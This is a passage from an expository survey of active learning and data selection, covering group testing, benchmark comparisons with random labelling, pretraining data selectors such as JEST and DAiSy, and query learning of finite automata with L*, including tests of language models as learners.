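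Other curators know the answer but can't invent examples. Hanneke and colleagues describe 2018 work by Ma and others on a teacher who must select from a random sample. One of its cases is the one-dimensional max-margin classifier, which puts its threshold midway between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". With 1,000 random examples and a true threshold of 0.5, the classifier's threshold is typically off by about 0.0005. But the sample contains about 250,000 pairs of one "no" and one "yes", and the midpoint of the best pair is usually within about a millionth of the true threshold. Training on that pair alone therefore gives a far more accurate classifier than training on all 1,000 examples, but the teacher must know the threshold to a millionth to identify the pair.

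Such a selection can fail badly with a different learner. A "no" at 0.2 and a "yes" at 0.8 teach the max-margin classifier a threshold of 0.5. A learner that takes the lowest "yes" as its threshold will settle on 0.8. A curator who can inspect the learner's current rule will notice this and add a "yes" at 0.5. Hanneke and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Dasgupta, Hsu, Poulis and Zhu of exchanges in which the replies are whole hypotheses instead of labels. Data gathering is then adaptive again, with the teacher adapting to the learner.

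None of this helps with things the curator has never encountered, such as the second lever in the caretaker's case.

### Questions written down in advance

Someone who knows the family of rules but none of the labels can write a list of questions for the learner. Goldman and Kearns call the list a universal identification sequence if the answers would distinguish every rule from every other. Once labelled, it is a teaching set for whichever rule is true. An adaptive learner could ask the same questions, so for exact identification the best adaptive learner needs no more questions than a fixed list does, and the teacher needs no more than the best adaptive learner. Group testing shows how much these numbers can differ.

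In 1943 Robert Dorfman proposed screening American recruits for syphilis by testing mixed blood samples. A mixture tests positive if at least one person in the pool is infected. Suppose 100 of a million recruits are infected. A teacher who knows which ones needs 101 tests to prove it to someone who doesn't know how many there are. The teacher tests each infected recruit alone, then tests everyone else in a single pool.

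Without a teacher, the same limit applies to fixed and adaptive designs. A million items contain about 2¹⁴⁶⁸ different sets of 100, and T tests can produce only 2ᵀ patterns of results, so finding the faulty set takes at least 1,468 tests. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), in *Group Testing*, describe an adaptive method that comes close to this limit by dividing the items into 100 groups and repeatedly halving each group to find the faults.

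A fixed design can do nearly as well if it puts each item into about ten of some 1,500 pools at random, so that roughly half the pools come back positive. As the number of items n grows, such designs need the same number of tests as the best adaptive method, to leading order, provided that the number of faults stays below about n^0.409 (some 280 here) and a small chance of error is acceptable. Each pool's result is close to a coin flip, and the other results do little to predict it, so waiting for earlier results before choosing the next pool helps little. *Adaptive group testing as channel coding with feedback* (2012) compares this with Claude Shannon's theorem that feedback from the receiver does not increase the capacity of a single-user communication channel.

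The same kind of test gives the opposite result when the faults follow a different pattern. In *Group Testing with General Correlation Using Hypergraphs*, Nikpey, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2024) consider a row of items in which the first i are infected, for some unknown i. A pool is positive exactly when its lowest-numbered member is infected, so testing the pool reveals no more than testing that one item. Among 1,000 items, an adaptive tester finds where the infection ends by binary search in about ten tests. A fixed design needs 999 tests to be certain, and 799 if it may be wrong one time in ten.

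The difference arises because questions become useless sooner in the row than in the random pools. Once a test shows that item 500 in the row is infected, the results for the first 499 are known, so any tests of them left on a fixed list are wasted. In the random pools, most questions stay informative whatever the earlier answers were. The same is true of measurements of a smooth function, so an even grid does about as well there as adaptive choice.

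The advantage of adaptive testing also depends on how much error is allowed. If there may be up to 100 faults among the million items and no error is allowed, a fixed design needs more than 5,000 tests, while an adaptive one still needs only about 1,500. With no error allowed, the number of tests in a fixed design grows at least as fast as the square of the number of faults, until testing every item separately takes fewer tests. Adaptivity gains nothing once faults make up more than 36.9% of the items, because no error-free method then beats testing each item on its own.

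Much of the benefit of adaptivity can come from a single round of feedback. *Optimal group testing* (2019) gives a two-stage scheme that needs, to leading order, no more tests than a fully adaptive one. Aldridge and colleagues describe another such scheme, in which the first stage identifies nearly all the faults, and the second checks each suspect and searches the remaining items for missed faults. In the row of 1,000, two rounds of about 31 tests each are enough. That is far fewer than 999 tests, but still six times as many as binary search needs over its ten rounds.

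During the Covid-19 pandemic, pooled testing mostly followed Dorfman's two-stage method, which tests everyone in a positive pool individually. The University of Cambridge used it to screen students in pools of around eight. Methods with more stages can need fewer tests, but laboratory results were too slow for many rounds of testing.

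## Measured savings from selecting labels and training data

Practical active learning ranks unlabelled examples by a score, because a large neural network has no list of surviving rules that a question could cut in half. The learner trains on a small labelled set, usually chosen at random, and scores every example in the pool. Annotators label the highest-scoring batch, the learner retrains on all the labels so far, and the cycle repeats. In *Loss-Based Active Learning for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (2026), the learner starts with ten random documents and their summaries, adds ten more per round for 15 rounds, and retrains from scratch each time.

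Most scores measure uncertainty, diversity or both. The most common uncertainty score is entropy, −Σ p log p over the predicted probabilities p of the possible labels, which is highest when the network assigns every label the same probability. Core-Set, a diversity method, picks the examples whose internal representations in the network are farthest from those of any example already labelled. BADGE computes how training on each example with its predicted label would change the network, then picks examples whose effects are large and different from one another.

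### Where the procedure breaks

Entropy is high both when the learner knows too little and when the outcome is random. The sticky lever has an entropy of 0.88 bits, close to the maximum of 1, no matter how often the learner pulls it. A learner that ranks by entropy will therefore keep pulling it long after it knows the success rate. A score called BALD avoids this by measuring how much several randomly altered copies of the network disagree. Once all the copies predict 0.7, the score drops to nearly zero. Outliers and mislabelled examples cause a similar problem, because they stay hard to predict and the learner keeps choosing them for labelling.

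At the start, the network has seen so few labels that choosing by its scores can be worse than choosing at random, which researchers call the cold start problem. Choosing in batches causes another problem, because the hundred most uncertain pictures may be near-copies of one another, and labelling one would have been enough. Lüth, Bungert and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation*, saw a failure of this kind on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. On a pretrained network, BALD did worse than random selection with 500 labels per round but matched it with 50.

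Data selected by one model can also be less useful for training another. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, let each of three text classifiers select data by uncertainty, then trained all three on each selection. In 14 of 16 comparisons, one of them, a recurrent network, did worse when trained on another model's selection than on random data. Labelled data often outlast the model that selected them, so the benefit can disappear when a new model is trained on them.

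### Comparisons with random labelling

Lowell and colleagues found little gain even when the same model chose the labels and trained on them. They tested three models on four text data sets, with budgets of 10% and 20% of the pool. Models trained on labels they had chosen beat the same models trained on random labels in 17 of the 24 cases, tied in one and lost in six. The differences ranged from −1.9 to +1.8 percentage points and averaged +0.3. Doubling the number of random labels raised accuracy by about 4 points on average, so the average gain from choosing was equivalent to roughly 6% more labels. Choosing worked more reliably for finding names of people, places and organisations in text, where it never did worse than random selection and the data one model chose usually helped the other model too.

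Lüth and colleagues compared five methods, including random selection, on five image data sets. Tuning the classifier properly helped as much as having five times as many labels, though the tuning itself used a labelled validation set five times the size of the starting set. This suggests that a better learning rate would have produced some of the gains that some earlier studies credited to active learning. With well-tuned classifiers, active learning still helped, mostly where some classes were rare. A random sample consists largely of the common classes, while a learner that has seen a few rare examples can look for more. BADGE never did worse than random selection, but entropy and BALD did on a data set of traffic images that the researchers had kept out of the tuning.

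Someone with a new task can't find out in advance which method will work, because comparing methods uses up the labels that active learning is supposed to save. Past benchmarks give little guidance. In *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (2025), Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which random selection beat most strategies in 89% of experiments, and a 2023 repeat of a large benchmark in which more than half the strategies had no significant advantage over random selection. They ran 4.6 million combinations of settings and attribute the conflicting results to choices such as batch size, starting set and even the code used for a strategy. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) found that the random baseline's reported performance also varies by as much as 13% between studies with the same data and settings, so a lead of a point or two over a single random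 run is very weak evidence of a real advantage. Language researchers surveyed for *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025) still listed doubts about whether active learning works among their reasons for not using it.

Pretrained language models have not made active learning more effective when labels are few. In *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples*, Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models with up to 8 billion parameters to translate from English into Afrikaans, German or Filipino. With 100 labelled sentences, six active learning strategies beat random selection in 7 of 54 configurations, by less than 2 points on a 100-point scale. At the significance level they used, chance alone would produce about three such wins. The results with 500 sentences were similar.

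To find out why, Flores and colleagues trained models on 100 random subsets of 100 sentences each. Test scores varied widely between subsets, but all the measures of uncertainty and diversity together explained only 5 to 15% of the variation. The order of the sentences during training mattered more than which sentences were used. Models learned most from sentences they could already translate fairly well, whereas the strategies tended not to select the easiest ones. A sentence far beyond a model's ability may be highly informative in principle, but the model may still learn little from it in a short training run.

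Some of the shortfall comes from the scores that strategies use to choose what to label. *BoSS* (Huseljic, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared current strategies on ten image data sets with an oracle that has access to all the labels. In each round the oracle takes 100 candidate batches, mostly proposed by existing strategies, retrains the network's last layer on each, and keeps the batch that raises test accuracy most. On ImageNet, with 1,000 labels per round for 20 rounds after a random start, the oracle's gain over random selection was about twice that of the best strategy. On easy data sets with ten or twenty classes, the strategies came closer to the oracle. No single strategy was best throughout.

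The oracle selects examples using labels it already has, so its lead is a rough estimate of how much a better choice of the same number of labels could achieve. It picks batches by their effect on the same test set used to score it, which inflates its result, but it tries only 100 of the vast number of possible batches, which lowers it.

### Robot demonstrations from uncertain states

Choosing the states from which to collect demonstrations clearly helped in a robot experiment by Karli and Fitzgerald (2026), in *RECALL*. They first trained a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, on recorded demonstrations. It then succeeded in 59.8% of trials on ten simulated manipulation tasks. During further trials, a separate predictor on the learner's side used the probabilities behind the model's actions to judge when the model needed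 help. At the first such moment in a trial, Karli and Fitzgerald reset the simulator to that state and recorded an expert demonstrating the rest of the task.

For comparison, they collected a passive set with the same number of demonstrations of the same tasks, each from the task's usual starting position. They mixed each set with the old data and retrained the model. Success rose to 72.4% with the demonstrations from uncertain states and to 60.2% with the passive set, over 500 trials each. On the five tasks that the new demonstrations covered, the rates were 49.2% and 33.2%.

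The passive demonstrations mostly repeated what the model could already do, while the others began where it was getting into difficulty, so it is unclear how much the uncertainty estimate itself contributed. Karli and Fitzgerald did not test demonstrations that began at random moments partway through a trial, which would also have shown the model how to continue from its own mistakes. Collecting from every uncertain state in a trial, instead of only the first, took more demonstrations and gave 68.4%, not significantly different from 72.4%.

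The advantage also depended on recomputing the averages and spreads that the software uses to rescale the robot's data before training. When Karli and Fitzgerald kept the values from the old data set, the model succeeded in 308 of 500 trials with the chosen demonstrations and 303 with the passive ones, which is no real difference. They suggest that the old values kept the model close to its earlier behaviour. The chosen data also did little good without the old data. At the usual learning rate, a model retrained only on the chosen data forgot much of what it knew and succeeded in at most 28.4% of trials. A much lower learning rate prevented the forgetting, but the model then learned little from the new demonstrations and reached only 62.8%.

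The experiment ran in simulation, where resetting to an awkward state takes no effort. It trained a policy, so its success rates do not measure how well a model predicts the effects of actions. Robots that collect data to improve a world model are a separate case.

### Selecting text and images for pretraining

Pretraining is the first phase of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text or images. Language models learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, so the labels come from the text itself. Selecting pretraining data saves computation and may also reduce the need for good text, which is running short.

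Curation means filtering the data once, before training. FineWeb-Edu, for example, consists of web pages that a classifier rated as educational. *OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes DataComp-LM, a 2024 project that supplied standard text collections and tests for comparing such filters. The alternative is to select during training. In the scheme *OptiSelect* (2026) describes, the program draws several times as many documents as it needs at each step, scores them with the help of the current model and trains on the top ones. This makes the model an active learner, although its choice is limited to documents in the training stream.

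*Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning* (Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2024) presents JEST, a method for choosing data to train a model that matches images with captions. JEST scores a batch by its "learnability", the current model's loss on it minus the loss of a reference model trained earlier on a smaller, carefully filtered set. The score is low when both models fail, as with a nonsensical caption, or both succeed, as with a familiar pair. The choice therefore depends on both the curator's filter, which determines what the reference model does well on, and the current model's loss, which shows what it has yet to learn.

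Both parts of the learnability score contributed to the gains. Ranking by the learner's loss alone gave smaller gains, which faded sooner as selection became stricter. This ranking also tends to favour noise in large uncleaned collections. Ranking by the reference model alone beat random selection, but learnability did better when the method discarded most of the candidates.

Scoring takes computation, however. When JEST kept the best fifth of the candidates, it needed 1 billion examples to match random training on 3 billion. Each step took 2.3 times as much computation, even with the reference model's scores stored in advance, so using a third of the data reduced total computation by a factor of about 1.3. Another version reduces the computation by scoring images at low resolution. Its best run matched a model trained on 40 billion examples with about a tenth of the computation. Some of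 that saving comes from training on half of each batch at low resolution rather than from selection.

For language models, Wang and colleagues reported that OPUS raised average accuracy on ten benchmarks by 2.2 points over random selection and cut computation eightfold, with scoring adding 4.7% to the computation. Fan and Jaggi (2026) found much worse results in *DAiSy*, where they compared OPUS with their own method on a model with 124 million parameters. Training on randomly selected data took 28.8 GPU-hours. OPUS was still behind after that much time and would have needed 209 GPU-hours to finish. The two papers used different models and targets, so OPUS may do better in its original setting. But Fan and Jaggi also cite a 2023 study which found that gains of this kind largely vanish for language models once the computation for scoring is included.

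DAiSy, from November 2026, makes scoring nearly free. Its score estimates how much one training step on a document x would reduce the loss on a target set of examples:

reduction ≈ η ⟨P∇L, ∇ℓ(x)⟩

Here η is the learning rate, ∇L and ∇ℓ(x) are the gradients of the loss on the target set and on the document, and P is the optimiser's rescaling. The score is high when training on the document reduces the loss on the target set. Ordinary training already computes the gradients of the documents it uses. DAiSy uses these gradients to fit a linear formula that predicts the scores of other documents from a stored numerical summary of each, and refits it as the model changes. This adds about 5.6% to the computation of training.

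DAiSy matched the final loss of random training on held-out questions from five reasoning benchmarks with 7.6 times fewer tokens for the 124-million-parameter model and 4.7 times fewer for one with 720 million. Its target was made from the training questions of the same benchmarks, so these factors measure how fast a model improves on questions like the ones used to select its training data. A fairer test against curation uses 721 highly rated educational web pages as the target. The table gives each method's average accuracy in per cent on eight benchmarks after 33.6 billion tokens, at its best setting.

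| How the training text was chosen | 124 million parameters | 720 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the web | 43.2 | 49.0 |
| Filtered once for educational quality | 45.1 | 52.2 |
| By fixed similarity to the target | 45.0 | 51.2 |
| By DAiSy, as the model learns | 46.5 | 53.1 |

For the larger model, the one-off filter gives about three quarters of the total improvement, and selection by the model itself adds the remaining 0.9 points. That gain also depends on the filter, because the filter's classifier picked the target pages.

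Fan and Jaggi also ran DAiSy with a target that resembled the web as a whole. This gave no gain over random selection, either in predicting web text or on the benchmarks, so the improvement seems to come from steering the model towards particular material. But steering made the smaller model in the table's last row worse at predicting ordinary web text. On average, it assigned the correct next token a probability about a quarter lower than the model trained on randomly selected text did. That loss may be acceptable in a system meant to answer science questions, but it is a bigger problem for a world model that has to be accurate in every state.

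Selecting data too narrowly can also hurt the model. In a run on six languages with benchmark questions as the target, the share of Chinese in the selected text rose from about half to about 80%, and predictions in the other five languages got much worse. When only 10 billion tokens were available, a DAiSy selector that weighted old scores heavily kept picking the same few documents, and the model overfitted to them. Giving more weight to recent scores fixed this.

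### Why the measured factors are so small

In the threshold problem, 12 chosen labels were as useful as 3,000 random ones, a 250-fold saving. Measured savings are much smaller, ranging from none to about tenfold, and selection sometimes requires more data than random sampling.

Much of the difference comes from the accuracy at which experiments stop, because exponential savings grow as the permitted error shrinks. If a learner has to find the threshold only to within 0.1, about 29 random examples or five chosen by binary search are enough, so the saving is only about sixfold even in this ideal problem. Most of Lowell and colleagues' text classifiers still misclassified a quarter to a third of the test examples.

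Imperfect models and noisy labels further limit the possible savings. In the best general bounds, choosing which examples to label reduces the leading term in the number of labels by a factor of about 1/β, where β is the error rate of the best rule in the family. If that rule is wrong on 20% of movie reviews, the factor is about five, ignoring unknown constants. Methods that people can run in practice have weaker guarantees. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (Langford and Schapire, 2015) presents one whose bound on the label count has a main term of 4θβn after n examples, where θ is the disagreement coefficient and β counts only errors in the region of disagreement. With θ = 2 and β = 0.05, this allows the learner to request labels for 40% of the examples. In the paper's experiments, the method typically beat passive learning, by an amount that depended on how carefully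 it was tuned.

Requesting labels in batches loses much of the benefit of adaptive selection. Ten labels requested one after another narrow the range for a threshold by a factor of 1,024, but ten requested together narrow it by a factor of only 11. Pretraining also reduces the possible savings, because a network that already separates most classes needs few labels, however they are chosen. Lüth and colleagues found that active learning generally gained less over random selection when the network had first learned from unlabelled images.

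The savings factors for pretraining data are not really comparable with the theorems, which concern the number of labels needed to learn a fixed task. JEST and DAiSy also change the mixture of training data, so their models reach a chosen target sooner partly because they learn less about everything else.

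## Questioning a hidden machine

Suppose a box has two buttons, *a* and *b*, and a lamp. The lamp is on whenever the number of times *a* has been pressed is divisible by three, so it starts on. Pressing *b* does nothing. Someone who doesn't know the rule can only press buttons and watch the lamp. The lamp is off after one press of *a* and after two, but pressing *a* again turns it on only in the second case. The lamp shows only part of the box's state, so the learner has to work out the rest from the history of presses.

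Such a box is a deterministic finite automaton. It has a finite set of states, an alphabet of inputs, a start state, and a transition function that gives the next state for every state and input. The states in which the lamp is on are the accepting states. A sequence of inputs is a word, and the automaton accepts a word if it leads from the start state to an accepting state. This is the simplest world model with hidden state, because every outcome is certain and the learner gets only one bit of information about the current state. Real places can be described the same way, and one test of language models treats Manhattan's street map as an automaton.

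*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) defines the two questions that learners usually put to an automaton. In a membership query, the learner picks a word and finds out whether the automaton accepts it. With the box, this means restarting it, pressing the word's buttons in order and looking at the lamp. In an equivalence query, the learner submits a complete automaton as its hypothesis. The answer is either "correct" or a counterexample, a word that the hypothesis accepts and the real machine rejects, or the reverse.

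Only somebody who already knows the machine can answer an equivalence query with certainty. Angluin instead has the learner test its hypothesis on random words and treat the first wrong prediction as the counterexample. To keep the total risk of accepting a hypothesis below δ when its error exceeds ε, the learner tests its i-th hypothesis on (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)/ε words. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first hypothesis needs about 370 words, and each later one needs about 70 more than the one before it. The guarantee covers only words drawn from the same distribution as the tests.

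### A run of L*

Angluin published the standard algorithm, L*, in 1987. Worrell (2017), in *Exactly Learning Regular Languages with Membership and Equivalence Queries*, presents it with later refinements by Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire. The learner keeps a list of access words, each leading to a different state, and a list of test words, which tell the states apart. It fills in a table with a row for each access word, a row for each access word plus one more input, and a column for each test word. Each entry records what the lamp shows after the row's word followed by the column's test word. If two rows differ, their words must lead to different states, because the same presses from the same state always give the same result.

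For the box, the learner starts with the empty word as its only access word and test word, so the table has a single column, "lamp now". The lamp is on at the start and after b, but off after a. No access word has an "off" row yet, so a becomes an access word. The lamp is also off after aa and ab, so their rows match the row for a. Every extension now matches some access word, and the learner can build a two-state hypothesis in which the lamp stays on until the first press of a and is off from then on.

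The equivalence query returns the counterexample aaa, after which the lamp is on. The learner looks for the point where its hypothesis went wrong, which it can find by binary search if the counterexample is long. The hypothesis puts the box in the same state after a and after aa, but one more press of a lights the lamp only after aa. So aa becomes an access word and a becomes a test word. The completed table is as follows.

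| Buttons pressed | Lamp now | Lamp after one more a | Same state as |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | on | off | |
| a | off | off | |
| aa | off | on | |
| b | on | off | none |
| ab | off | off | a |
| aab | off | on | aa |
| aaa | on | off | none |

The first three rows are the states, and the other four supply the missing transitions. For example, the row for aaa shows that a third press leads back to the start. The second equivalence query confirms the hypothesis. The run took ten membership queries and two equivalence queries.

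In general, if the smallest correct automaton has m states and k possible inputs, and the longest counterexample has n letters, the learner needs at most m²(k + 1) + m log₂ n membership queries and m equivalence queries. Worrell's short proof uses the fact that access words lead to different states, so there can never be more than m of them, and each counterexample adds at least one. Suppose somebody repairs the sticky lever in the vault building, and a blindfolded visitor can tell only whether they are in the vault. This automaton has 12 states and four inputs. With counterexamples of up to 20 steps, L* needs fewer than 800 membership queries and at most 12 equivalence queries.

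*A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (Mascherbauer and Aichernig, 2026) gives the first computer-checked proof that the algorithm works. It shows that if every counterexample from the teacher is genuine, L\* always stops, and its automaton is never larger than the smallest correct one. For the automaton to be right, the teacher must also never confirm a wrong hypothesis. A learner that relies on too few random tests therefore tends to end up with a model that is too simple, like the two-state version of the box.

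The method works well on software, which is easy to restart. Mascherbauer and Aichernig list cases in which researchers used learned automata to find security flaws in implementations of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and violations of the standard in implementations of SSH, a protocol used for remote logins. Other researchers have extended L* to Markov decision processes, where outcomes are random.

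### A robot that cannot start again

Every membership query begins at the start state, but a robot in a building can't undo what it has done. Rivest and Schapire (1989), in *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences*, gave the first provably effective algorithms for a learner that can't reset the machine. A homing sequence is a series of inputs whose outputs always reveal the machine's final state. For the box, a single press of *a* is a homing sequence. If the lamp goes from on to off, the count is now one more than a multiple of three. If it stays off, the count is now two more than a multiple of three, and if it goes from off to on, the count is now a multiple of three.

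The robot starts without a homing sequence, so it has to find one while it learns. It runs a separate copy of L* for each pattern of outputs that its current sequence produces. If the same query within one copy gets two different answers, the sequence has failed to distinguish two states, and the robot lengthens it. With probability at least 1 − δ, Rivest and Schapire's algorithm finds a correct description in time polynomial in the size of the automaton, the length of the longest counterexample and log(1/δ). The algorithm still needs a teacher to supply the counterexamples.

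In some environments, the robot can do without the teacher too. *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* describes a learner that starts with one long random walk and bases its later experiments on it. If the walk visited every state, the learner will always learn the right automaton. This is practical in environments where a random walk soon reaches every state. No method helps a robot learn more about places it can't return to. If it falls into a cellar with no stairs, it can only learn about the cellar from then on.

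### The same machine from a log

A passive learner has a list of words, each marked "accepted" or "rejected", and would naturally look for the smallest automaton that fits the list. E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that this problem, like finding the smallest teaching set, is NP-hard. Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth later showed that it remains NP-hard even if the automaton's size may be as large as any fixed power of the smallest size. The problem is easy if the list contains every word up to a given length, but the number of such words doubles with each extra letter, and the problem is NP-hard again if even a small fraction of them is missing.

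These results did not rule out a learner that predicts well without writing down an automaton. Kearns and Valiant ruled this out in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* by turning codebreaking into a learning problem. In public-key encryption, anybody can encrypt a message, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can therefore encrypt as many messages as she likes and pair each scrambled text with its correct decryption. These pairs are labelled random examples of the decryption rule. If she could learn the rule from them, she could read other people's messages.

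Kearns and Valiant showed that, with a suitable encoding of the examples, a fairly small automaton can carry out the decryption. An efficient passive learner for automata could therefore break RSA, a widely used encryption system, whatever form its predictions took and even if they were only slightly better than guessing. L* learns the same automata efficiently because it can query words that no encrypted message would contain, and the answers reveal the states one by one. Freund, Kearns and colleagues (1996) write in *Efficient Learning of Typical Finite Automata from Random Walks* that "experimentation provably helps" here, assuming the codes are secure.

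Random examples can give a passive learner enough data, but no efficient way is known to find an automaton that fits them. There are about 10⁴³⁰ ways to wire up an automaton with 100 states and two inputs. One that errs on more than 1% of random words has a probability below 0.99ᴺ of fitting N random examples. With N = 100,000, the chance that at least one such automaton fits them all is below 5%. So with unlimited computing power, the passive learner could test every automaton with 100 states on 100,000 examples and take any that fits. L* may need about 31,000 membership queries for a machine of this size, which is not vastly fewer, but it avoids this search by building the automaton as it goes.

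### A hundred switches and an unreliable lamp

Noisy parity is a simpler problem with the same kind of gap. In one example, a panel has 100 switches, some of which are connected to a lamp. The lamp is on if an odd number of the connected switches are up, except that one reading in ten is wrong. The learner has to find out which switches are connected. An automaton with about 200 states can compute the noise-free rule, since it can go through the switches in order and store only its position and whether the count so far is odd or even.

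A passive learner sees random settings of all 100 switches. Without noise, each reading is a linear equation, and the elimination method taught in school can find the connected switches from slightly more than 100 readings. With noise, this method fails because it adds equations together and their errors accumulate. A sum of 20 equations is right only 50.6% of the time. About 300 random readings are still enough in principle, because the true set of switches agrees with about 90% of them and every other set will almost certainly agree with far fewer. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ sets to check. Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman published a method in 2000 that is only slightly faster than exponential, and cryptographers have built codes on the assumption that the problem is hard.

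An active learner can take two readings that differ in a single switch. If the switch is connected, the lamp should change. The comparison is right when both readings are right or both are wrong, which happens 82% of the time. With 40 such pairs for each switch, the learner gets all 100 switches right with probability above 95%. It should change the other switches between pairs, in case the same setting always produces the same error. This method takes 8,000 readings, far more than the 300 a passive learner needs in principle, but the only computation is counting.

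### Machines that resist questions

For some families, learning remains computationally hard even when the learner can ask questions. Angluin and Kharitonov, in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, used codes that stay secure even against an attacker who can have any message decrypted before seeing the one to be broken. A learner with membership queries is in the same position as that attacker. If such codes exist, as standard cryptographic assumptions imply, no efficient learner with membership queries can predict general Boolean formulas, or devices that run several automata and accept a word if at least one of them does.

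The second result holds even though a single automaton can always reproduce the combined behaviour. That automaton can need as many states as the parts' state counts multiplied together. Ten three-state boxes make a machine with up to 59,049 states, and each further box triples that maximum. A building with 20 doors, each open or shut, has over a million possible states. L* is efficient relative to the number of states, so its guarantee means little for an environment with many independent parts.

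A different description can sometimes avoid this explosion. For example, suppose a robot in a ring of 20 lamps sees only the lamp in front of it and can step left, step right, or switch that lamp on or off. The ring has 2²⁰ states, but each of the robot's possible experiments is equivalent to one of 40 questions, which ask of each lamp whether it is on and whether it is off. In *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata*, Rivest and Schapire call this number the diversity of the machine. It can be as small as the logarithm of the number of states, and they designed learners whose work depends on the diversity rather than the number of states. The ring is easy to learn because the robot can inspect each lamp separately, whereas a single answer from Angluin and Kharitonov's device doesn't reveal what each part is doing.

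Angluin and Kharitonov also found that questions can fail because the learner can't construct an informative one. Suppose a rule answers "no" to every input that lacks a valid digital signature. The random examples come with signatures, but the learner can't forge one, so any new input it invents gets a predictable "no". They applied this idea to rules in disjunctive normal form, such as "(A and B) or (C and not D)". If strong enough one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, these rules are either efficiently predictable from random examples alone or not efficiently predictable even with questions.

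The password problem defeats a learner however much it can compute. Consider a machine that accepts exactly one word of n letters, each a or b. It needs only n + 2 states, one for each number of correct letters so far and one for failure. Each wrong guess rules out only that guess, so a learner with membership queries alone may need 2ⁿ − 1 of them, as Angluin showed. For n = 20, that is 1,048,575 queries for a machine with 22 states. The hidden section of wall posed the same difficulty, but here the number of places to search grows exponentially with the size of the machine. (A lock that shows whether each letter is right is a different matter, since the learner can then find the letters one at a time.)

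L* can learn the password machine because the teacher reveals the password. Its first hypothesis is that the machine accepts nothing, and the only possible counterexample is the password. If random tests replace the teacher, they will almost certainly miss the password, and the learner will accept a hypothesis that is right on all but one in a million of the 20-letter words. This is excellent accuracy by the usual standard, but the hypothesis is wrong about the one sequence of actions that matters. Somebody who knows the password can supply it in a single recording, so curated data beat the active learner here by a factor of about a million. Angluin later proved that equivalence queries alone are not enough to learn automata efficiently either.

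### Typical machines from one random walk

The hardness results for passive learning concern the worst automata. Freund and colleagues studied automata in which an adversary chooses how the states are connected, but a coin flip decides whether the lamp is on in each state. The learner watches a random sequence of inputs and, at every step, either predicts whether the lamp will be on or answers "don't know". For nearly all such automata, their learner makes only a polynomial number of errors in total, even though it doesn't control the inputs.

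The learner recognises a state by its signature, the pattern of lamp readings that would follow every possible short sequence of inputs. With random lamps, the signatures of two different states almost certainly differ within 2 log₂(n²/δ) steps, where n is the number of states and δ is the permitted chance of an untypical automaton. Sequences this short turn up by chance often enough for the learner to fill in the signatures. If the machine resets after each "don't know", the learner never makes a wrong prediction. Without a reset, it uses a version of the homing sequence that works only when the outputs match a certain pattern. The method also works if an adversary chooses the bias of each coin, within limits.

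The password machine is far from typical in this sense, because its lamp is off in every state but one and the signatures of most states look alike until the last few letters. Many real environments give more frequent feedback, so the result is encouraging for learning from recordings. But a polynomial bound can still be very large. With a reset, the bound on the number of "don't know" answers grows like (n⁵/δ²) log(n/δ), which is already about 200 million for ten states and δ = 0.05, ignoring constants. A random walk may also take exponentially long to reach some states. The learner makes few errors in those states only because it rarely visits them, but a world model needs to be accurate there too.

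### Language models as teachers and learners

A language model can act as the teacher if the rule is only described in ordinary language. In *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query* (2026), Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez asked GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, whether various binary numbers were divisible by three. It was wrong more than half the time on several numbers, and for those, repeating the question and taking the majority answer made an error more likely.

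Their learner therefore compares states statistically. If 10% of the answers are wrong, two words that lead to the same state will get different answers on about 18% of tests, because exactly one of the two answers is wrong that often. The learner treats two states as different only if the rate of disagreement is clearly higher. It provably reaches the right automaton, but only if the counterexamples come from a source that makes no errors, such as a simulator. Chen and colleagues also had the language model write a short program to check words, and this program answered all the membership queries consistently.

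In *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026) tested language models as learners. They sampled 80 random automata with two inputs, 20 in each of four size ranges from 2–3 to 8–9 states. Six models could make membership and equivalence queries. Their limit was twice the number used by whichever of L* and TTT, a more efficient successor from 2014, needed fewer. The models saw all their earlier queries and the answers, but not their earlier reasoning.

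The classic algorithms L* and TTT identified all 80 automata. At eight to nine states, no language model succeeded in more than 25% of runs. The best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used 45.8% more queries than TTT in the runs it solved at this size. At four to five states it succeeded in 85% of runs, while the three models that ran without step-by-step reasoning solved no automata with more than three states. A larger query budget helped some models much more than others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved no automata with as many queries as the better classic algorithm used, but solved 55% with twice as many.

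The models often failed to use what they had already learned. Menaged and colleagues counted a query as uninformative if it repeated an earlier one or submitted an automaton that previous answers had ruled out. L* and TTT never make such queries. After about 60 steps, even the most consistent language model made about one uninformative query in five. Gemini 3.1 Pro also relied heavily on equivalence queries. L* never needs more of them than the automaton has states, but Gemini exceeded that number in 92.5% of cases. This occasionally helped. Gemini identified the rule "contains at least one b" with three equivalence queries, while L* took six queries and TTT nine.

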